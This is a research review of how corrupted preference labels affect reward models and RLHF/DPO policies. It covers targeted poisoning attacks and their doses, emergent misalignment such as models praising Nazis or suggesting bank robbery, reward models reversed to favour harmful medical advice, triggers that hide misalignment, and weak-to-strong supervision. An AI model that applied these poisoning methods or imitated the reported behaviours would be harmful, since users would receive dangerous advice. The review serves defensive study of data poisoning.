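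Yang and colleagues say this result shows that an attacker *needs* a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset, but the theorem shows only that such a number is sufficient. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but it falls as the clean dataset grows. If an attacker starting with no data would need N comparisons, then an attacker adding to n clean ones needs at least N − n, since some of the clean data might happen to help the attacker. With N at 360 and n at 42,537, this minimum is negative, so it doesn't rule out an attack of any size.

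They also conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting policy. This is consistent with the experiments in which DPO was easier to corrupt, because the conclusion depends on the same minimum and doesn't apply when the clean dataset is large.

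## Which values give way most easily

The same dose can do very different amounts of damage depending on the value it targets. For the attacks on values in POISONBENCH, Fu and colleagues kept the same trigger but took their comparisons from UltraFeedback, where every answer has separate ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. In each attack they reversed 5% of the labels, choosing pairs in which the answer with a much lower rating on the target value would now win. They then measured how far a corrupted model's average score for that value fell below a clean model's, on a scale where clean models scored roughly 40 to 75:

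| Value attacked | Smallest fall | Median fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21 | 43 | 58 |
| Instruction-following | 15 | 40 | 48 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Honesty | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Honesty fell least in all 22 models, and truthfulness second least. Fu and colleagues describe both as more resilient. The order also held when they corrupted 3% of the data and used a date as the trigger. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness fell from 63 to 27, while its truthfulness fell from 71 to 62. In the separate test of DPO on Llama-2-7B, helpfulness fell by 37 points and harmlessness by 23.

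### Whether honesty is robust

A fall of 5 points in honesty is smaller than a fall of 43 in helpfulness only if a point means the same on both scales. One automatic reward model, ArmoRM, scored each value separately, and Fu and colleagues don't report how low each score can go. In Llama-3-8B, the attacks lowered helpfulness from 64 to 16 and honesty from 71 to 64. Suppose ArmoRM would give a deliberately useless answer 10 points for helpfulness and a deliberately dishonest one 61 for honesty. The model would then have lost about 90% of the helpfulness it could lose and about 70% of the honesty, which are much closer than the falls in points. The comparison with harmlessness has the same weakness, because ArmoRM's safety and helpfulness scores are based on different datasets.

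Relying on a single judge also lets its quirks affect every result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models can turn a slight pattern in their training data into a stronger preference. For example, if ArmoRM gives high honesty scores to answers with a careful tone, a model could become less honest without its score falling much.

The corrupted pairs raise a further problem. To make the attack hard to spot, Fu and colleagues chose pairs of nearly equal overall quality. The overall rating appears to be the sum of the four separate ratings, so an answer that was much worse on the target value had to be better on the others. In this table, "winner" means the answer that the corrupted label favours:

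| Value attacked | Rating on that value (winner / loser) | Overall rating (winner / loser) | Length in words (winner / loser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.4 / 4.3 | 14.2 / 14.4 | 163 / 230 |
| Instruction-following | 2.1 / 4.5 | 13.1 / 13.5 | 178 / 173 |
| Truthfulness | 2.6 / 4.9 | 13.1 / 13.3 | 205 / 155 |
| Honesty | 2.1 / 4.4 | 12.9 / 13.3 | 174 / 163 |

In the honesty attack, the winning answers were 2.3 points worse on honesty but about 2 points better on the other three values combined. The four ratings overlap, since an answer that misstates a fact will often lose points for both truthfulness and honesty. Rewarding truthfulness therefore partly offsets the attack's penalty on honesty.

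Differences in answer length may also explain part of the pattern. In the original UltraFeedback data, preferred answers average 222 words and the others 169, so a model trained on them learns to write long answers. The truthfulness attack also favoured longer answers, so a model could satisfy many of its corrupted labels without changing much. The helpfulness attack favoured shorter answers. It may have taught models to be brief when the trigger was present, and a brief answer can be honest but lack useful detail. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because the instruction-following and honesty attacks used pairs with similar differences in length and rating, yet the median fall was 40 points for one and 5 for the other.

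Some of the pairs may not have been about dishonesty. In one example that Fu and colleagues print, a user asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. One answer makes up a plot and is rated 1 for honesty, while the other points out that the book doesn't exist and is rated 5. In another example, the user asks for an implausible answer to how often a man was born. "Once" is rated 5 for truthfulness, and "a thousand times a day" is rated 1. In both examples, the low-rated answer did what the user had asked. Training on such pairs would teach a model to make things up on request, which isn't lying. A few printed examples can't show how common such pairs were, but if they were common, that would help to explain why the honesty attack did so little.

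A fair comparison between values would match the corrupted pairs for length and for the size of the gap on the target value, and hold the other ratings equal. It would also score every model on all four values. Fu and colleagues report only the value under attack, so we can't tell from their results whether the helpfulness attack also made models less honest. Several judges, including people, would grade the answers alongside some deliberately bad ones to show how low each score can go. For truthfulness, researchers could also use factual questions with known answers. The existing results show that this particular attack on helpfulness worked far better than the one on honesty, but they are weak evidence that honesty is robust in general.

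Even a fair test of these four values would miss most moral errors. In the sister's loan example, answer B tells the user that the sister would have asked if she wanted the money. This answer addresses the question, sounds helpful and contains no claim that a judge could easily check. A model that learned to give such answers every time might score no lower on any of the four values.

### Random errors and targeted ones

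Safety appears robust in a very different experiment. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones, and their results on RewardBench differ by type of question. As before, only about half of the replaced labels end up wrong:

| Labels replaced | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
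| 25% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

Replacing half of the labels lowered the safety score by only 0.02, but lowered the reasoning score by 0.19. On a second benchmark, the safety score fell from 0.87 with clean data to 0.82 with three quarters of the labels random. The reasoning scores are less reliable, because a model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668, higher than the model trained with half of the labels intact. The apparent weakness of reasoning may therefore be partly chance.

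Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety send a clearer signal. The formula for random flips supports this, because a preference that nearly all raters share keeps a bigger lead at any given rate of error. Targeted corruption is different, because what matters then is how many correct labels the errors have to outnumber. Suppose a dataset covers these two subjects:

| Subject | Comparisons | Labels for the better answer | After 30% random flips | Targeted flips that erase the preference |
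|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help a stalker | 500 | 95% | 68% | 225 |
| Being frank about a weak essay | 10,000 | 65% | 56% | 1,500 |

Random noise harms frankness more, leaving it with a narrow majority. But an attacker, or a group of raters who share a mistaken view, could use less than a sixth as many labels to erase the preference for refusing to help a stalker.

One experiment has found such a reversal in real reward models. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. They reversed 5% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, among the pairs that most strongly taught safe behaviour, or among the pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scored furthest apart. They then tested the models on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench:

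| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, aimed at safety | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5%, widest reward gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |

Whether safety or chat appears more robust depends on which labels were flipped. Safety held up better than chat under random flips, but worse under flips aimed at safety. Even at a dose of 0.5%, or about 510 comparisons, the flips aimed at safety lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points and barely changed its chat score. Flips on the pairs with the widest gaps damaged both, but chat much more. Safety plausibly withstood random flips better because nearly all of the training data concerned safety, so thousands of correct labels made up for the wrong ones. The models had much less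 evidence from which to learn about ordinary chat. The random flips lowered chat by only about 5 points, though, and at smaller doses the chat scores moved up and down by a few points without a steady trend.

These results concern safety questions with fairly clear answers, but raters' judgements of harm aren't always so consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in a particular direction, so adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't average it out.

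A small bias shared by raters matters most where opinion is evenly divided. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which the state raters are in while they work shifts the share who prefer an answer from 50% to 53%. This creates a lead of 0.12 where there was none. If the same three-point shift instead lowers agreement from 95% to 92%, the lead shrinks from 2.94 to 2.44, but the ranking does not change. A mild shared bias, even one whose result nobody would call an attack, can therefore decide contested moral questions most easily.

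### Truthfulness when the user is mistaken

Truthfulness fell only slightly on POISONBENCH, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on sycophancy. Public reward models favoured the user's mistake on 30% to 40% of factual prompts without any deliberate corruption of their preference data.

The two findings concern different things. The truthfulness attack used pairs in which one answer was rated less truthful for any reason. Perhaps few of these were the mixed pairs that Shapira and colleagues studied, in which one answer agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects them. The test prompts were also a general sample. Suppose 3% of them contain a false belief, and a corrupted model now endorses every one, which lowers its truthfulness score on those prompts from 70 to 30. Its average score would fall by only 1.2 points, which could be read as resilience even though the model had stopped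 correcting users.

"Truthfulness" covers several habits, such as stating facts accurately, correcting a user and admitting ignorance, and a model can lose one while keeping the others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that nearly all users seem to value truthfulness but define it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Ratings for truthfulness may therefore combine different standards, and corrupting the ratings needn't damage any one standard much.

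### Values that appear rarely

If errors have to outnumber correct labels on the same subject, values with few comparisons should be easy to distort. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, counted how often different values appear in HH-RLHF. They drew up a list of human values from journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies, and five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 examples. These were the shares:

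| Value | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers agreed closely with one another on a trial set of 200 examples. They also found unethical answers that raters had marked as preferred. When they applied a classifier trained on their own labels to two other datasets, they saw a similar pattern, with knowledge and information at the top and values such as justice and well-being at the bottom.

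If the same shares hold throughout the HH-RLHF training data, about 5,000 comparisons concern justice and rights, and about 59,500 concern information seeking. By the earlier rule, erasing a preference that 90% of labels support requires errors in 40% of the comparisons on that subject. That would be about 2,000 errors for justice and rights (1.2% of the dataset) and 23,800 for information seeking (15%). This calculation is a large simplification because it treats everything under each heading as a single question, but it shows why values that are rare in the data might be easier to erase.

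The true number for justice could be lower. Obi and colleagues recorded which value an example expresses, but not whether the two answers differ on it. If both answers to a question about prisoners' rights respect those rights, the comparison doesn't teach respect for them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that the preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback usually take similar stances and differ mostly in style. If the answers differed on justice in only a fifth of the 5,000 comparisons, 400 errors would be enough.

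The claim that rare values are easier to distort remains an inference, because Obi and colleagues did not corrupt any data. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) offers some indirect support. When a dataset contained conflicting majority and minority opinions, DPO increased the reward margins for the majority's choices, while the margins for the minority's choices stayed negative and fell further. But a value that seldom comes up isn't necessarily a minority opinion, since raters might agree almost unanimously about justice in the few comparisons that involve it.

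The nearest experiment suggests that the number of comparisons is a poor guide to how easily a model takes up a value. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, combined four public preference datasets and looked for pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value. If that answer had lost, they reversed the label so that it won. They used DPO to train eight models on the pairs for each of 15 values, then counted how often the models' answers expressed the value. These are some of the averages at a β of 0.1:

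| Value | Training pairs | Answers expressing the value |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 71% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 14% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 47% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 2% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 50% |
| Violence | 637 | 3% |

Justice had less than a quarter as many pairs as curiosity, but the models expressed it more than three times as often. However, the test favoured justice, because all 6,360 prompts concerned political issues, where justice comes up naturally and curiosity may not. The models also received an instruction to express the value. In models that had already been through preference training, the pairs alone raised the average rate only from about 3% to about 4%, so the instruction probably accounted for most of the increase there. Arora and colleagues were trying to strengthen each value, so their results may not show which values are easy to reverse.

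Their results for harmful values again depend heavily on the test. Models trained towards deception expressed it in only 9% of their answers about politics, but this may not mean that honesty held firm, because the models trained towards deception or violence refused less often than before on a set of 500 harmful instructions.

To test directly whether a value's rarity in the data affects how easily it gives way, researchers could choose two values on which raters agree equally strongly, vary how many comparisons concern each, and reverse the same number of labels for both.

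### Politics, fairness and moral foundations

Political opinions allow a cleaner design, because researchers can reverse the labels without changing the answers. Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer throughout the other. Both versions used the same answers, so differences in length or quality can't explain why one stance might be easier to instill.

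The outcome depended on what the model already tended to say. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B with DPO on the supporting version raised the share of supportive answers by 53 percentage points. Training on the opposing version shifted the model partway, but opposition didn't become its main stance, even though every label favoured it. PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, changed the share of supportive answers by at most 2 points in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on drift from the starting model, and lowering the penalty's weight, β, did allow larger changes.

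They conclude that the examples a model imitates before preference training largely set its values, and that ordinary preference data rarely changes them. Some of their own results suggest the second claim is too strong. Training on unmodified UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 20 points with PPO and 27 with a related method, SimPO, but only 1 with DPO. The changes on abortion were smaller. Nobody had selected UltraFeedback for its politics, so ordinary judgements of quality can apparently shift a model's political stance.

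Neutrality may be especially easy to lose in such an experiment. Each pair contained one answer for and one against, so no label rewarded a neutral answer. The 53-point gain in support had to reduce the combined share of neutral and opposing answers. Raters who disagree strongly about immigration could also make neutral answers less common if each prefers a one-sided answer to a balanced one.

Measuring neutrality is difficult too. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that gave balanced answers to all 84 of its political prompts, although measurements of its internal state still showed a lean to one side. Earlier studies reported that language models lean left, but they usually made the models choose between fixed options. A model may look partisan on a questionnaire but neutral in conversation, where it can qualify its answers. A researcher who corrupted comparisons about politics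 could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the test.

The evidence on fairness is thinner. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) argues that raters' prejudices become part of the reward model and then spread to the policy, and proposes adding fairness constraints when training the reward model. These constraints address prejudice already in the data, but the paper doesn't establish how many prejudiced labels it takes to make a model unfair.

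Some researchers sort moral concerns into "foundations", such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models represent five of these as separate directions in their internal activity after learning to predict text, and that later training rearranges this structure without creating it. This may be one reason why some values withstand a good deal of noise, since a reward model only has to learn from the labels which of its existing distinctions to use. It could equally make a value easier to reverse, because a model trained on consistent errors can use the same distinction but learn to prefer the wrong side.

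In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on bad answers to trivia questions or on bad computer code, then gave them a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. The trivia models moved towards the opposite pole from the original models, with an especially large change on care versus harm. The code models showed smaller and less consistent changes. The models were trained to imitate the bad examples rather than to learn from preference comparisons, and none of the examples targeted a particular foundation. The large change on care therefore can't establish that care would give way first if raters' judgements about it were wrong.

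## Whether bad feedback on one subject spreads to others

The change in the trivia models' moral answers is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. If mistaken feedback spreads in the same way, raters who are wrong about debts could worsen an assistant's answers about lying or loyalty, even if every label on those subjects is right.

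Nearly all of this research concerns models that learn by imitating example answers. The main test on reward models dates from October 2026.

### Reward models that came to prefer harmful advice

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with two strong public reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that had each been trained on 26 million comparisons. They trained each model on 1,000 more, all medical or all financial, and always labelled the harmful answer as better. In one comparison, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly say this was probably a febrile seizure, but the one labelled as better says there is usually no need for emergency care, while the other says a doctor should see the child that day. The users in these prompts never state a belief or a plan, so the models couldn't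 just learn to agree with them.

The test used 799 new comparisons on eight subjects. A different language model wrote them, so that the reward models couldn't rely on the style of the training answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher. "Politeness" refers to a control experiment with harmless labels.

| Subject of the test | Original model | After politeness training | After medical training | After financial training |
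|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Finance | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Careers | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Law | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Across the seven subjects outside each version's training, the medical version preferred the harmful response in 86.0% of pairs and the financial version in 97.3%. For the Qwen-based model, the figures were 91% and 95%.

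There was little sign of this on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training. Both versions still beat the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9, so a developer choosing by overall score would have picked a model that prefers harmful advice over one that doesn't. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively, but was still fairly high. The models seem to have learned to prefer calm, plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

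The spread was also weaker on the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used. The medical version preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs and the financial version in 37%. The rates were highest on requests for advice, at 69% and 90% for a question about a husband. Neither version preferred the harmful answer more than 3% of the time on a question about men and women or on another about historical figures. The spread was greater in the Qwen-based model, at 24% and 51% overall.

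Relationship advice is the subject closest to the sister's loan, and medical training affected it least. This may be partly because the original Llama-based model had its widest reward margin between good and harmful answers there (43.6, compared with an average of 37.1), so training had more to overcome. But margin size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the original Qwen-based model had a slightly wider margin on technology than on relationships, and medical training still reversed 85% of the technology pairs, compared with 69% of the relationship pairs.

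### How the order reversed

For the politeness control, Puri and Prakash took 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the politer answer in each pair as better. The Llama-based model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of test pairs, or 19.4% when they retrained all of its weights instead of training a small added set. The politer answers also tended to be longer, vaguer and more hedged, and the harmful answers in the test were often the more reassuring ones. Raters who merely prefer a gentle tone might therefore push a reward model slightly towards bad advice.

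Comparing the control with the harmful training helped Puri and Prakash to work out how the reversal happens. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The score depends on how far the arrow points in one fixed direction. In the original Llama-based model, the arrows for the good and harmful answers to a question were about 28 degrees apart. After training they were only about 4 degrees apart, whether the labels had favoured politeness or harm. Multiplying the average length of the arrows by how far they point in the fixed direction gives these average scores:

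| Training | Good answers | Harmful answers | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.1 | −7.0 | 37.1 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Medical harm | 0.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| Financial harm | −0.8 | 2.8 | −3.6 |

All three kinds of training made the model represent good and harmful answers as nearly alike, but only the harmful labels then made it prefer the harmful ones. The timing fits this account. After 10 of the 63 training steps with harmful labels, the margin had already fallen to 8 or 9 points, but the model preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs in the medical version and 3% in the financial one.

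The margins may shrink because that is the quickest way to reduce the loss. When a label favors an answer that the model scores 37 points below the other, the loss is about 37, and giving both answers the same score cuts it to 0.7. This explanation fits the politeness result less well, because the original model had no strong preference between those answers. Puri and Prakash also have not shown that a reward model must shrink its margins before it can reverse them.

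The smaller margin matters even if it never reverses. Suppose a developer has set β, the penalty on drift, to 10 to suit the original scores. A margin of 37 then multiplies the odds of a good answer over a harmful one by about 40, but a margin of 3 multiplies them by only 1.35. A thousand harmless labels about politeness could therefore remove most of the pressure against harmful advice.

### Comparison with language models

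Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same pairs, either by having them imitate the harmful answers or with DPO. They then checked how often each model found the harmful answer more probable, after adjusting for length. The ranges cover medical and financial training:

| Built on | Original language model | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model |
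|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than DPO. Part of the gap probably comes from DPO's loss, which can fall a long way while the good answer is still more probable than the harmful one. A reward model's loss stays high until the harmful answer scores higher.

The language models' answers changed much less than their preferences. On the eight open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after imitation training, and none of 800 were after DPO.

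These experiments can't show what a small share of bad feedback would do, because all 1,000 added comparisons were corrupted. The 26 million earlier comparisons didn't dilute them, since the new training didn't reuse those. Puri and Prakash properly tested only this number of corrupted comparisons. They repeated one case with 1,500 pairs and got a similar reversal, but they also changed the number of training steps. Most of the results come from single runs, and both reward models came from the same laboratory. Nobody has trained a policy on the reversed reward models, so it is unknown whether an assistant would pick up their preferences.

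### When a policy learns from a bad grader

An earlier experiment at OpenAI comes closer to answering that question. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train versions of the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Each version trained on questions about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models received only scores for their own answers and never saw examples of bad ones. As training went on, they gave more malicious or unethical answers to questions on other subjects, especially if they had started without safety training. The grader was a language model instructed to reward errors. A reward model trained on mistaken comparisons would probably reward them less consistently.

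Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues studied open-weight models in *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (May 2026). According to Puri and Prakash's summary, reinforcement learning with a language model as grader caused more misalignment than imitation of the same number of examples, and rewards that looked harmless were enough to cause misalignment. The policy first needed a short warm-up of imitation training, presumably for the same reason that the brand-name attacks worked best on policies that already mentioned the brand.

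Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 wrong answers on each of eight subjects, including health, personal finance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. One version trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a bad sign because honest mistakes are more likely to be subtle.

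To find the cause, the researchers broke the model's internal activity into components and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced them. The researchers suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters when it first learns to predict text. On their account, becoming more like a character who gives bad advice is an easy way for the model to fit bad examples, but it also makes the model adopt the character's other habits.

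If that is right, the spread should depend on what kind of person would have given the wrong answer. Betley and colleagues found some evidence for this. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code to use in a class, the model learned to write the same code but behaved normally on unrelated questions. A person who thinks that the sister's silence cancels the debt need not be malicious either, so the effects of labels expressing that view might spread less than those of deliberately harmful advice. A harmless purpose doesn't fully prevent the spread, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later gave one of these classroom models, GPT-4.1, the same questions with a note that the user was preparing a class, and it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

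### How dependable the spread is

Later studies have found large differences between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found that misalignment consistently spread beyond code in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The spread appeared late in training, and they could avoid it by stopping earlier while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that training for too long causes the spread. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on bad advice has caused broad misalignment in much smaller models after a single pass through the data.

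In the widest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of training. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The Qwen model's score may be low because the training method left part of its unusual architecture untouched and so had little effect on it. Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment.

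An average can be small even when one behaviour changes a lot. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception, and deception rose in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that effects varied across questions, and they could partly predict the effects from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. A developer who tests a model on only a few general questions could therefore miss the subject where the damage is worst.

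### Mixing good feedback with bad

No one has repeated the reward-model experiment with good comparisons mixed in, so the evidence on mixtures comes from models trained to imitate answers. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but in the code data it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic-persona component became more active when only 5% of the examples were wrong, although the model still passed every test of its behaviour at that level.

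A few hundred bad examples on one subject can be enough to make a model's answers on others misaligned, if there are no good examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, caused just as much misalignment, although training on 1% caused little. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers selected.

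Adding a small amount of good data on other subjects can suppress most of this spread. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,400 bad answers about one subject and added 5% more examples from a general set of good answers. They chose these either at random or by looking for answers that misaligned models found much less probable than a normal model did. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

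| Subject of the bad examples | General questions, no good data | General questions, random good data | General questions, selected good data | Trained subject, no good data | Trained subject, selected good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

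Random good examples cut the spread by 78% to 95%, and selected ones by at least 92%. Neither kind stopped the model from giving bad answers about the subject it had trained on. This was intentional, because Kaczér and colleagues wanted a method that leaves customers free to train a model as they like. Someone worried about mistaken feedback would also want to correct those answers, which presumably takes good examples on the same subject, and as many as concentrated errors require.

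Dubiński and colleagues argue that mixing in good data may hide the spread instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they told the model to write its answers, which had nothing to do with programming, in a format that resembled computer code, 22% were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25% when it made up 90%. Some misalignment remained even when it made up only 5%.

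The cue can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. By analogy, an assistant trained on mistaken labels about debts might pass general tests and still give bad advice about honesty or loyalty when a conversation involved money.

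Good training afterwards also helps, though it is less clear how much is needed. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour in a model trained on insecure code with just 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 good examples, 0.4% of answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the original training.

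Most preference datasets cover many subjects, so mistaken labels on one subject would normally be mixed with thousands of sound labels on others. Judging by the imitation experiments, that should keep most of the spread out of ordinary conversations. The risk is greater when a model is later trained on a single subject, for example when a company adapts a public reward model using comparisons from its own financial advisers. That is much closer to what Puri and Prakash did, and the developer would have to deliberately add sound comparisons on other subjects to limit the spread.

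## Whether models copy wrong labels or correct them

Correctly labeled comparisons on other subjects limit how far bad feedback spreads, but they leave the bad labels in place. The model might correct some of those labels, because it has read a great deal about debts and promises before it sees any comparisons. Its trainers might also find the bad labels and give them less weight. Or the model might give the answers its raters want even though it concludes in its own reasoning that they are wrong.

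### Students that outdo their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the difference the student had made up:

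share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model reaches with correct labels. If the teacher scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied every mistake would recover nothing.

On 22 language tasks, students nearly always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between teacher and ceiling. They did much worse on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a teacher at 65% and a ceiling of 75%, recovering 10% would mean a student at 66%. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the difference as an open question. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 points when the student first learned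 to predict the text of the answers, without seeing which had won. It reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which they call cheating.

ETHICS is a benchmark of everyday moral judgements with five parts, and the 22 tasks included four of them: justice, deontology (duties), virtue and utilitarianism. The deontology questions are close to the loan example, since many give a request and an excuse and ask whether the excuse is valid. But Burns and colleagues replaced the task names with numbers in their charts, so readers can't tell which results are for the moral tasks.

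The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models and did name some of the datasets. A teacher with half a billion parameters labelled examples for a student with 8 billion, and the student outperformed the teacher on 21 of 25 datasets. The other four included three parts of ETHICS. Every model scored above 0.999 out of 1 on those three parts, so there were hardly any mistakes to correct. Such high scores from such a small teacher suggest that the questions, as prepared for the test, may have given away the answers. The student did outperform its teacher on the remaining part of ETHICS, but a single dataset is weak evidence about morality.

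Later work extends the idea but does not settle the moral case. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* reports that students also outperformed their teachers in those three areas. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes using the teacher's labels only where the student probably doesn't know the answer, and the student's own labels elsewhere. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far a student can improve. These limits depend heavily on the teacher's quality, and the paper also warns that a student trained for too long will start to learn the teacher's mistakes.

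### Which mistakes a student drops

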